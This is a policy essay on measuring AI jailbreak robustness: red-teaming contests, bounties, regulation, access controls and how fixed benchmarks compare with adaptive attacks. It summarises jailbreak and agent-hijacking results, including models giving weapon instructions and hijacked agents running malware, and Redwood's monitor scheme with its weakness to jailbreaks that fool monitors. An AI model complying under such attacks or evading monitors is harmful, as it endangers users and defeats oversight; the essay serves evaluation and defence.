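Gray Swan's largest contest so far began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The heaviest duties in Illinois's bill begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size could pay for all the prizes with 0.06% of that revenue. Smaller developers would find the prizes harder to afford, which is a reason to limit an adaptive testing requirement to large companies or to models with dangerous abilities.

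Skilled testers may be harder to find than money. The best performer at tricking chatbots in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on AI agents take more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. About 15,000 people belong to the arena's online community, but Gray Swan has had to work hard to keep them interested, and it now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. But if a law suddenly required expert red-teaming of every new model and every major change, developers and governments would compete for the same few experts.

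Automation should reduce the expert time that adaptive testing requires. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A regulator could run automated attackers often and reserve experts for new models and major changes. The regulator could also accept a simpler safety case. Clymer and colleagues, for example, let a developer assume that attackers always benefit from a high number of answers per day. This reduces the research needed but raises the estimated risk. A company with strong safeguards might prefer that to paying for a more exact study.

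### Private tests, competitions and bounties

Some cheaper designs fall between a published benchmark and a full adaptive test. The simplest is to keep the questions private and replace them regularly. This makes it harder to train on the test, but the test is still static if its attacks never change. Someone also has to find good new attacks, and competitions are one way to do so.

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, reports on 78 models, and combines private test items with attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. Gray Swan has run 19 of these competitions since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Thousands of competitors adapt their attacks, and Gray Swan can then use what they find to test new models.

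In a competition that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About a quarter of the contestants broke a model at least once. Overall, 2.8% of messages succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the messages were spread evenly, each model received about 219,000, and even at a success rate of 0.3%, contestants broke GPT-6.1 Terra more than 600 times. Many of those breaks may have used the same idea.

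The results also depend on which models the contestants attack. CAISI analysed an earlier competition in hijacking AI agents with hidden instructions, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked all 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a tester should collect attacks that worked on the best-defended models, because attacks collected mostly from weak models would make a well-defended model look safer than it is.

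However, old attacks can't fully replace new ones. The contestants tailored their attacks to the models they faced, and a later model may have different weaknesses. A pass on the stored attacks should therefore count for less as those attacks age, unless people also keep attacking the new models.

Bug bounties can keep people looking for jailbreaks after a competition ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from accepted participants who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, but doesn't pay for these reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude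 jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can use just a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Some bounties run for only a month or two and cover a narrow type of attack or a single product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to run all year and cover many kinds of harm. This would suit the last step of an adaptive regime, since new jailbreaks can appear at any time. It would also give skilled people a reason to report jailbreaks they might otherwise publish or sell.

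A lack of reports may mean only that nobody tried very hard to find a jailbreak, or that the developer ignores the messages it receives. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. For a bounty to count as a test, the developer should at least publish how many people took part, how long they spent and what it paid for a success. An unclaimed $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is better evidence that a model's safeguards work than an unclaimed $500 reward.

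### Putting it into law

Neither the adversarial testing requirement in the EU's AI Act nor the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal sets out a full procedure like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, and the AI Act doesn't require the attacker to adapt.

Proposals for standards contain some of the missing wording. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers "report how safeguard adequacy is reassessed and updated when new findings emerge". It would also standardise reporting on how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do when they succeed. It calls for shared benchmarks and false refusal rates too, so its standard would combine fixed and adaptive tests. That seems sensible, because a regulator needs fixed tests to compare companies and adaptive tests to find what the fixed ones miss.

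The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, received similar advice in 2024 while drafting voluntary guidance on misuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2024), asked it to strengthen its guidance on red-teaming. CDT wanted developers to include subject experts on their red teams, teach the teams common ways to bypass safeguards, and ensure that they "interact with the models in realistic deployment environments". A regulator could make each of these a requirement and check compliance from a developer's records, without judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

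Existing risk management standards won't settle the details. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from Oxford University, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most such standards for AI predate frontier models and mainly address narrower systems. They divide the open problems into those where experts lack scientific or technical consensus, those where frontier AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where experts agree on what to do but companies don't do it properly. They deliberately propose no solutions, but their division is useful for deciding what to put into a law.

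A legal duty works best where experts agree and companies lag behind. It is hard to find a security argument against testing the product customers will use, or against retesting it after a major change to its safeguards. There is much less agreement on how many hours of expert testing are enough, or how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could therefore require both kinds of test by law and have a public agency set the minimum effort for each level of danger. The agency would need to revise those minimums often, since automated attackers may soon do in an hour what takes a human expert a week.

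## The case against letting robustness results steer policy

Some critics think governments should give little weight to benchmark scores or red-teaming hours when deciding how to treat a model. They point out that nobody has yet built a frontier model that resists every jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes this to how models learn. A model learns from examples where to start refusing, and the boundary it learns is only approximate, so some harmful requests will always get through. Anthropic also thinks full robustness is probably impossible. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours in April 2026. It also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours, and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

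The critics disagree about what should guide policy instead. Some would strengthen society's defences against misuse, others would regulate the company, and others would limit who can use a model's most dangerous abilities.

### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Their argument would hold even if nobody could jailbreak a model. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and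 a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

Some people can do harm without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak test wouldn't reveal that danger. CAISI ran into the same problem with its hacking tasks for GLM-5.2. Narayanan and Kapoor also call jailbreaks "potentially fixable".

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, these would be email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They think someone can always misuse a model, so they would keep red-teaming but change its purpose to finding out what attackers will soon be able to do and warning the defenders.

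They allow some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. A developer can also supply some of the missing context by checking who the user is. Wybitul (2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and checking whether the user has the verification each category requires.

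The argument from context has become weaker for biology since 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that year that information about creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were physical. But Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, cites evidence that models can outperform experts on questions about laboratory technique, one of those hard parts. Someone who wants weeks of such help may have to reveal the purpose, and then it matters whether the safeguards hold.

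Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept that AI may lower some information barriers, but they would intervene at later steps of an attack, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. For cybersecurity, they point to the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Society responded with better software, faster patching and bug bounties rather than by restricting access to computers.

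They set a high bar for rules on what AI companies may release, because such rules act on harm that hasn't happened yet and burden toolmakers instead of criminals. But they accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they see some value in voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders more time to prepare.

Better defences outside the model take time and money. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that such defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", and in 2026 they admitted that the US government is bad at the coordination their plan needs. Rescorla agrees that defences against misuse must mostly lie outside the model, but thinks attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity and may keep it for some time. Attackers can use AI to find the same flaws as defenders and exploit them before patches reach users. A hospital that will take two years to replace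 its software would benefit if model safeguards slowed attackers down in the meantime.

GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* favors measures that reduce or respond to harm because they interfere less with legitimate use, but it accepts fairly blunt limits on a model's abilities if the possible harm is severe enough.

### Regulating the company

A law could also regulate developers as companies, regardless of a particular model's properties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives sample wording that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

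Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each product. Regulators supervise banks as a whole because a bank's internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

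This approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune and combine existing models, and a law that requires a test for each new one has to specify which changes count. Jailbreak tests make this especially awkward, since a developer can change a product's robustness by adjusting a classifier without touching the model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company might instead report at regular intervals on its tests, its precautions and any dangerous abilities it had found, with extra reports before major changes. They also mention stricter options but don't choose between them. These range from having a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

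They mainly criticize using training compute to decide which models a law covers, so their paper is only indirectly a case against jailbreak scores. But they also warn that if a law takes effect only when a developer finds something dangerous in its model, the developer has a reason not to look, and this applies to jailbreak tests too. A rule that banned sales after a company's own testers found a universal jailbreak would reward companies for hiring weak testers.

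Illinois's bill is partly company-based, combining a computing threshold for models with a revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants federal law to go further. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. To judge adequacy under ARI's remedy, a regulator would need to know whether a company's safeguards work, a question that company-based rules partly avoid.

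Liability would make companies pay for harm without prescribing how to prevent it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general sue for damages if they didn't. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they opted in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Ball and Ramakrishnan have written together but differ on whether regulation should replace this kind of liability or use it.

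Jailbreak tests would probably matter under either liability or certification. A court would want to know how hard the developer had tried to break its own safeguards, and a certifier would need some evidence before issuing a certificate. Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy", and jailbreaks complicate it further because the user has deliberately defeated the developer's precautions. Damages also come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and might exceed what the company could pay.

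### Restricting who gets access

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024) argues for restricting access because models can be jailbroken. It assumes that developers may never make models much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 was, and discusses how they could still sell a model with dangerous knowledge of biology.

Under its plan, the developer removes the most sensitive biology from the general model's training data and offers a separate biology model to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several AI monitors check the conversations, and human experts review the most suspicious ones. The developer permanently bans anyone they catch seeking a weapon and refers the case to the FBI. It also bans people for attempting a jailbreak.

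The monitors don't have to be very good, because an attacker needs many answers and the company has to catch only one request. If the monitors catch each harmful request with probability d, and an attacker makes n requests, then

chance of catching the attacker = 1 − (1 − d)^n

With d at 5% and n at 100, the chance of detection is 99.4%. If the attacker needed only ten good answers, it would be 40%. The formula also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected, whereas someone with a jailbreak that reliably fools both the model and the monitors could make all 100 requests unnoticed. Redwood Research acknowledges that its plan would fail in that case, but hopes that bans would leave attackers too few attempts to find such a jailbreak.

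Even at 99.4%, about one of every 200 attackers would succeed. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, Redwood Research would therefore want the company to close the biology service or make it much more reliable.

The plan suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can't easily separate hacking skill from general programming. Redwood Research doubted that companies could check the identity of everyone who uses their main service. It thought they could tolerate more misuse there, because limiting cybercrime damage to less than $100 million might only require keeping harmful requests below 100,000. That estimate is less credible now that models such as Kimi K3, working as agents, can sometimes complete a long simulated attack.

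CNAS lists identity checks and withdrawing public access completely among the possible responses to a dangerous jailbreak. Anthropic already restricts access in a similar way by reserving Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Such restrictions also shut out some legitimate users, such as a small hospital's security staff who can't pass the vetting.

### Attackers who switch models

Strict rules for well-defended models may achieve little if attackers can use other ones. FAR.AI compared four models and found very uneven safeguards. It writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. Rescorla argues that well-funded attackers will get useful help from AI whatever the leading companies do, because at worst they can run an open-weight model on their own computers and accept slightly poorer results.

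FAR.AI showed how weak a capable open-weight model's safeguards can be. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every request when they asked plainly, but their three attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain and took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was a jailbreak already shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, which worked on the new model without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

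Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or the judge's error rate, but judge error could hardly explain a score of 98%. Even if their judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of failed attacks, as the judge in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark did, about 97% of the attacks would still have worked. That benchmark, published five months later, used different attacks and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. A regulator who saw only that result would have been much less worried.

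The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, so the safeguards failed without anyone removing them from a downloaded copy. DeepSeek can improve the version it hosts but can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

How much attackers lose by switching depends on the gap in ability between models. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind the leader and open models less than a year. He adds that good software around a model can make up for some of the difference. For example, a company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable hacking results with a much smaller and cheaper model. Still, the best American models did far better than Kimi K3 in the joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI, so an attacker who had to switch to it would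 have lost a good deal of ability, at least for a while.

The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why such gaps keep closing. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. Schneier likewise thinks a ban can only provide a delay, and doubts that governments can use it well.

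Displacement also weakens two of the critics' proposals. A law that covers only the biggest spenders can miss a dangerous model from a smaller developer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. Redwood Research says its plan does nothing about open models, and suggests that developers not release the weights of the most dangerous ones until better defences exist. Defences outside the model, such as DNA screening and software patches, don't have this weakness because they work the same whichever model the attacker used.

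### Why the results still matter

A safeguard can be useful even if someone will eventually break it. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* describes security as aiming to make attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that attackers avoid them or fail. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's later successes show that such resistance may not last, but few criminals have its skills.

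The displacement argument assumes that attackers switch models easily. FAR.AI expects most of them to try several, but points out that some may give up, settle for something less harmful or attract attention while they search. It has no figures for how often this happens, and the rate probably differs between impulsive teenagers and organised groups.

Safeguards that delay an attacker also give the company time to notice the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that misuse is much easier to spot across an account's hundreds of requests than by judging each request as it arrives, and that the fear of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. A company loses this advantage when an attacker moves to a downloaded model, which nobody else can monitor.

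Governments also have fewer alternatives to safeguard tests than they once did. When models were too weak to help with a weapon, a developer could justify a release with capability tests alone. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, METR's Lawrence Chan says that developers of stronger models must instead show that their countermeasures work. He thought the field was "not at all" ready for this. The tests have improved since then. A government that ignored them would have to treat two equally capable models alike, even if one took minutes to jailbreak and the other took weeks.

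The critics' alternatives also depend on test results. Toner's adaptation buffer requires knowing which dangerous abilities are coming, so Toner supports trials of how much models help people make biological weapons. Jailbreak tests matter too, because if anyone can easily jailbreak the newest model, the public has its dangerous abilities on the day of release and there is no buffer. Redwood Research would check the access controls it proposes by having several red teams, with experts in both biology and AI, try to make about 50 varied requests for help with bioterrorism without being very likely to get caught. This adaptive test would measure whether the company can catch attackers, and a regulator who relied on restricted access would need the result.

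## Does a good score on a fixed test predict resistance to a determined attacker?

Most fixed tests report an average over many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts covering 100 techniques, ten for each. If a model fails all ten prompts for one technique and passes the rest, its attack success rate is 1%, yet anyone who finds that technique will succeed every time. A model that fails one prompt from each of ten techniques would also score 1%, but it would be much harder to exploit.

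A tester can tell these models apart by also publishing the success rate of the best technique, which is 100% for the first model and 10% for the second. With only ten prompts per technique, though, luck can inflate this maximum. If all 100 techniques really worked 1% of the time, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one succeeded on two or more prompts. Testers can reduce this problem by retesting the most promising techniques on new requests, as FAR.AI did in the later rounds of its leaderboard tests.

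Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If 300 randomly drawn attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb,

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of attacks, if all of them failed

so it takes about 3,000 failed attacks to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

This calculation applies only to attacks from the collection the tester drew from. No amount of testing with those techniques can put an upper limit on the success rate of a newly invented one. The draws must also be independent. If the 300 prompts are ten versions each of 30 techniques, and each technique either always works or never does, the tester has made only 30 draws, and as many as 10% of such techniques could still work.

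### Attacks designed for one model

An experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how much a new attack can change a result. CAISI tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test of agent hijacking in which an agent does routine tasks in four simulated settings, such as an office or a bank. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest of them succeeded against it 11% of the time.

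Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red-teamers had not designed them for those.

This is good evidence because the model stayed the same and the attackers couldn't tailor their work to the final tasks. The 11% score was low because the old attacks were weak. The fixed test had also recorded a real improvement, since this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor. A buyer who saw only that comparison would have had no warning of the 81%.

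The experiment covered one model, which is now two years old. It also tested agent hijacking, where the user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. CAISI doesn't say how many hours the red-teamers spent, so we can't tell from the result how determined an attacker would have to be. But the result was not peculiar to that model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

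An average over different goals can also mislead. CAISI measured how often attacks got an agent to do each of five tasks, and the average success rate was 57%. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It was much less likely to steal the user's files and send a ransom demand. Another task, sending a harmless email to a stranger, counted as much toward the average as running the malicious program.

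### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco compared fixed prompts with attacks that unfold over a conversation. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reports that in an earlier study of open-weight models, Cisco used its own AI Defense tool and found that attacks over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it benefits when customers think that models need outside protection.

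Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report Cisco's results for 15 closed models. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. The testers also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. Here are the success rates for nine of the models:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
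| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off did almost equally badly on single prompts. But in conversations, Nova 2 Lite was the most robust of all 15 models and Grok 4.1 Fast was the least. A regulator with only the single-prompt scores would have treated the two models as equivalent.

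Low failure rates on the single prompts were more informative. Every model that failed fewer than 5% of the single prompts also failed fewer than 25% of the multi-turn attacks. That is still high for a model with dangerous knowledge, but far below the 73% and 88% at the other end of the range.

The results for the three Nova models suggest that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker who can adapt could always begin with a prompt from the fixed list, so a strong adaptive attack should do at least as well on the same request. But the multi-turn attacks did much worse than the single prompts against the Nova models. Conley and Chang sort the two sets by different lists of harms, and they chose some of the single prompts for their high success rate. Differences in the requests may therefore explain part of the change in the ranking. Cisco's multi-turn attackers may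 also have missed weaknesses that the fixed prompts exposed, in which case a regulator would want both tests.

Small differences in the multi-turn column don't mean much. Each model faced about 466 attacks, spread over fewer than 100 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation aren't independent. Five models had rates between 12% and 14%, which are too close to rank reliably using Cisco's data. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product might have, and relied on the success labels already in Cisco's data.

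A fixed test may also partly measure how capable a model is. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on fixed adversarial tests correlate strongly with general ability, while scores on adaptive tests correlate with it much less. A more capable model could therefore score better than its predecessor on a fixed test without being much harder for a skilled person to jailbreak.

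### Two results for Grok 4.5

In July 2026, xAI and FAR.AI published very different results for Grok 4.5. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model, when under attack, complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of the card's release and found that 63 of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques were universal jailbreaks, as were 385 of 500 combinations that an expert had put together.

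The two tests had little in common:

| | xAI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Prompts that Grok should refuse, with no number or topics given | 360 requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
| Attacks | A "continuously updated" set, with one or several turns | 1,500 fixed combinations, some with scripted follow-up messages |
| Judge | Not described | Three automated scores, which FAR.AI checked against human labels |
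| Result | Share of prompts answered | Number of attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain |

The choice of requests probably explains a good deal. Half of FAR.AI's requests were plainly malicious. The other half asked for specific technical information without stating a bad purpose, and FAR.AI had outside experts check that the information had little legitimate use. A model that looks for signs of bad intent could miss the second kind.

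xAI's other results also suggest that its jailbreak test used relatively easy requests. Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of prompts in a general set of harmful queries, failed to refuse 3.3% of dangerous chemistry queries, and complied with 7.8% of the harmful, borderline and dual-use requests in an internal hacking test. The card doesn't mention jailbreaks for any of these three tests, yet all three rates are higher than the 0.73% under attack. Attacks may sometimes make a model more suspicious. But it seems more likely that the jailbreak test contained more requests that Grok readily refuses.

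The attacks differed too. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published techniques they used, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely. xAI says that its set includes recent and newly observed techniques, and that it treats the remaining failures as cases to monitor and patch. Patching failures is a sensible way to improve a model, but if a developer then scores the model on the same prompts, the score will overstate resistance to new ones. xAI doesn't say in the card whether it keeps a separate set for scoring.

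The judges' effect on the results is harder to determine. FAR.AI's judge seldom counts a failed attack as a success, so its errors can't explain hundreds of universal jailbreaks. xAI's judge could have been too strict or too lenient, and nobody can correct for its errors without a description of it.

Even with the same requests, attacks and judge, the two headline figures could look far apart, because xAI reports an average and FAR.AI counts the best attacks. A universal jailbreak works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five equally large domains, which is at least 15% of all the requests. If 63 attacks in 1,000 did only that and the other 937 never worked, the average success rate would be

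0.063 × 15% ≈ 0.9%

This is close to xAI's 0.73%. The real average in FAR.AI's random search was almost certainly higher, since some attacks that weren't universal will still have worked on a few requests. But the calculation shows that dozens of reusable jailbreaks can exist even when the average rate is about 1%.

The same calculation doesn't reconcile the expert's attacks with xAI's figure, because 385 universal jailbreaks among 500 imply an average of at least 11.6%, about 16 times what xAI reported. Most of the difference must come from the requests, the attacks, the judge or the safeguards. The safeguards are a possible cause because xAI says the model "may be augmented" with extra filters, and FAR.AI tested only the version that software developers reach through xAI's online service. Both organisations ran the model at its high reasoning setting, so the amount of reasoning doesn't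 explain the difference.

FAR.AI's result shows that xAI's number was a poor guide to how Grok 4.5 would handle requests about weapons and hacking, though it doesn't prove that the number was wrong. FAR.AI, an outside tester, found the weakness using fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones, so the comparison is also a reason to be wary of letting a developer choose its own fixed test.

### What fixed scores can predict

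A failure on a fixed test is reliable evidence, because an attacker with a working universal jailbreak doesn't need to adapt. Fixed tests also seem to identify large differences between models. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* allows a direct comparison because it used the same 7,826 harmful goals and the same panel of judges throughout:

| Type of attack | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
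|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.04% | 0.17% | Not tested |
| One rewritten prompt, with no feedback | 0.42% | 3.00% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 5.02% | 8.52% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every row, so the fixed templates put these two models in the right order. The attack with a single rewritten prompt, which also doesn't adapt, ranked all three models in the same order as the adaptive search. (Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which makes comparisons with it less certain.)

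The size of the difference between the models depended on the attack. With a single rewritten prompt, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 18 times the rate against Fable 5, but with adaptive search it was less than twice as high. Someone who had seen only the single-prompt result in the second row would have greatly overestimated how much safer Fable 5 was against a persistent attacker.

Results from fixed templates don't show how often an adaptive attack will succeed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, fixed templates achieved at most 1.0% of the goals against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. Adaptive search achieved more than eight times as many against Opus 4.8 and about 23 times as many against Fable 5. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the adaptive attacker could also make more attempts per goal. But most of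 the adaptive attacker's successes came within the first one or two rounds of changes, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Tests by different organisations sometimes identify the same models as weak. GPT-5.2 did far better than Grok 4.1 Fast on Cisco's single prompts, and XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives GPT-5.2 a worst-case safety score of 82%, compared with 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. XSafeAI also found that models often blocked fixed templates but were highly vulnerable to more sophisticated multi-turn attacks. The fixed prompts correctly identified the weaker model, but a failure rate of 24% or 34% gave little indication that a worst-case score could be as low as 4%.

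The evidence that a good score on a fixed test predicts resistance is weaker for the best-defended models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, yet UK AISI jailbroke each model within hours. The tests took place at different times, so OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in GPT-5.5 before FAR.AI's test. Even so, a regulator shouldn't take a clean result on a fixed test to mean that an expert would need weeks to jailbreak the model.

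A good score on a fixed test may still mean that an attacker needs hours to jailbreak the model, instead of the 15 minutes that were enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the evidence for this comes from a few models and from testers with different skills and goals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also evidence against it, because the model had a good resilience result in the MLCommons benchmark.

Answering this question would take a larger study. Researchers would run one fixed test on a few dozen models, then give the same red team a set number of hours with each model, without revealing the scores, to see whether models with better scores took longer to jailbreak. The answer would probably depend on which models they included. Among all models on the market, the correlation might be strong, because some have hardly any safeguards. Among GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the researchers couldn't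 measure a correlation, because all four had the same result in FAR.AI's test, zero universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues write that fixed attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models, where adaptive methods can be particularly effective.

Failing a fixed test is good evidence that a model should be held back. But a regulator can't use fixed-test scores to decide which of two well-defended models should be allowed to have the more dangerous abilities, and well-defended models are the ones a frontier regulator most needs to know about.

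### Leaked test items

A score on a fixed test also loses value if the developer has trained on the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that this is common for tests of ability. Audits found that more than 45% of the material in some question-answering benchmarks overlapped with text that models could have learned from. When researchers hid an answer option in a well-known multiple-choice test, GPT-4 filled it in correctly 57% of the time, far more often than chance.

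These figures don't apply directly to jailbreak tests. Memorising the answer to a chemistry question makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is, but learning to refuse a leaked jailbreak prompt does make it safer against that prompt. A developer that ignored published attacks would be negligent. However, two models could get the same score even if one has a general defence and the other has only learned to refuse a list of known prompts.

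A tester could check whether a good score reflects a general defence or familiarity with the test by writing new versions of the public attacks and comparing the results. If 1% of the old prompts and 2% of the new ones succeed, the defence is fairly general. If 40% of the new ones succeed, the old score mostly measured familiarity. This method doesn't require access to the training data, which developers rarely share. For a fair comparison, the new versions must be about as strong as the old ones.

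Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping the questions secret until the test begins, replacing some of them in every round, and publishing the retired ones so that others can check them. Gray Swan follows part of this approach in its benchmark for AI agents. It gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models, holds back other data for future tests, and plans to add new attacks every three months. Developers can fix the weaknesses found in the contest, while the score still depends on prompts they haven't seen.

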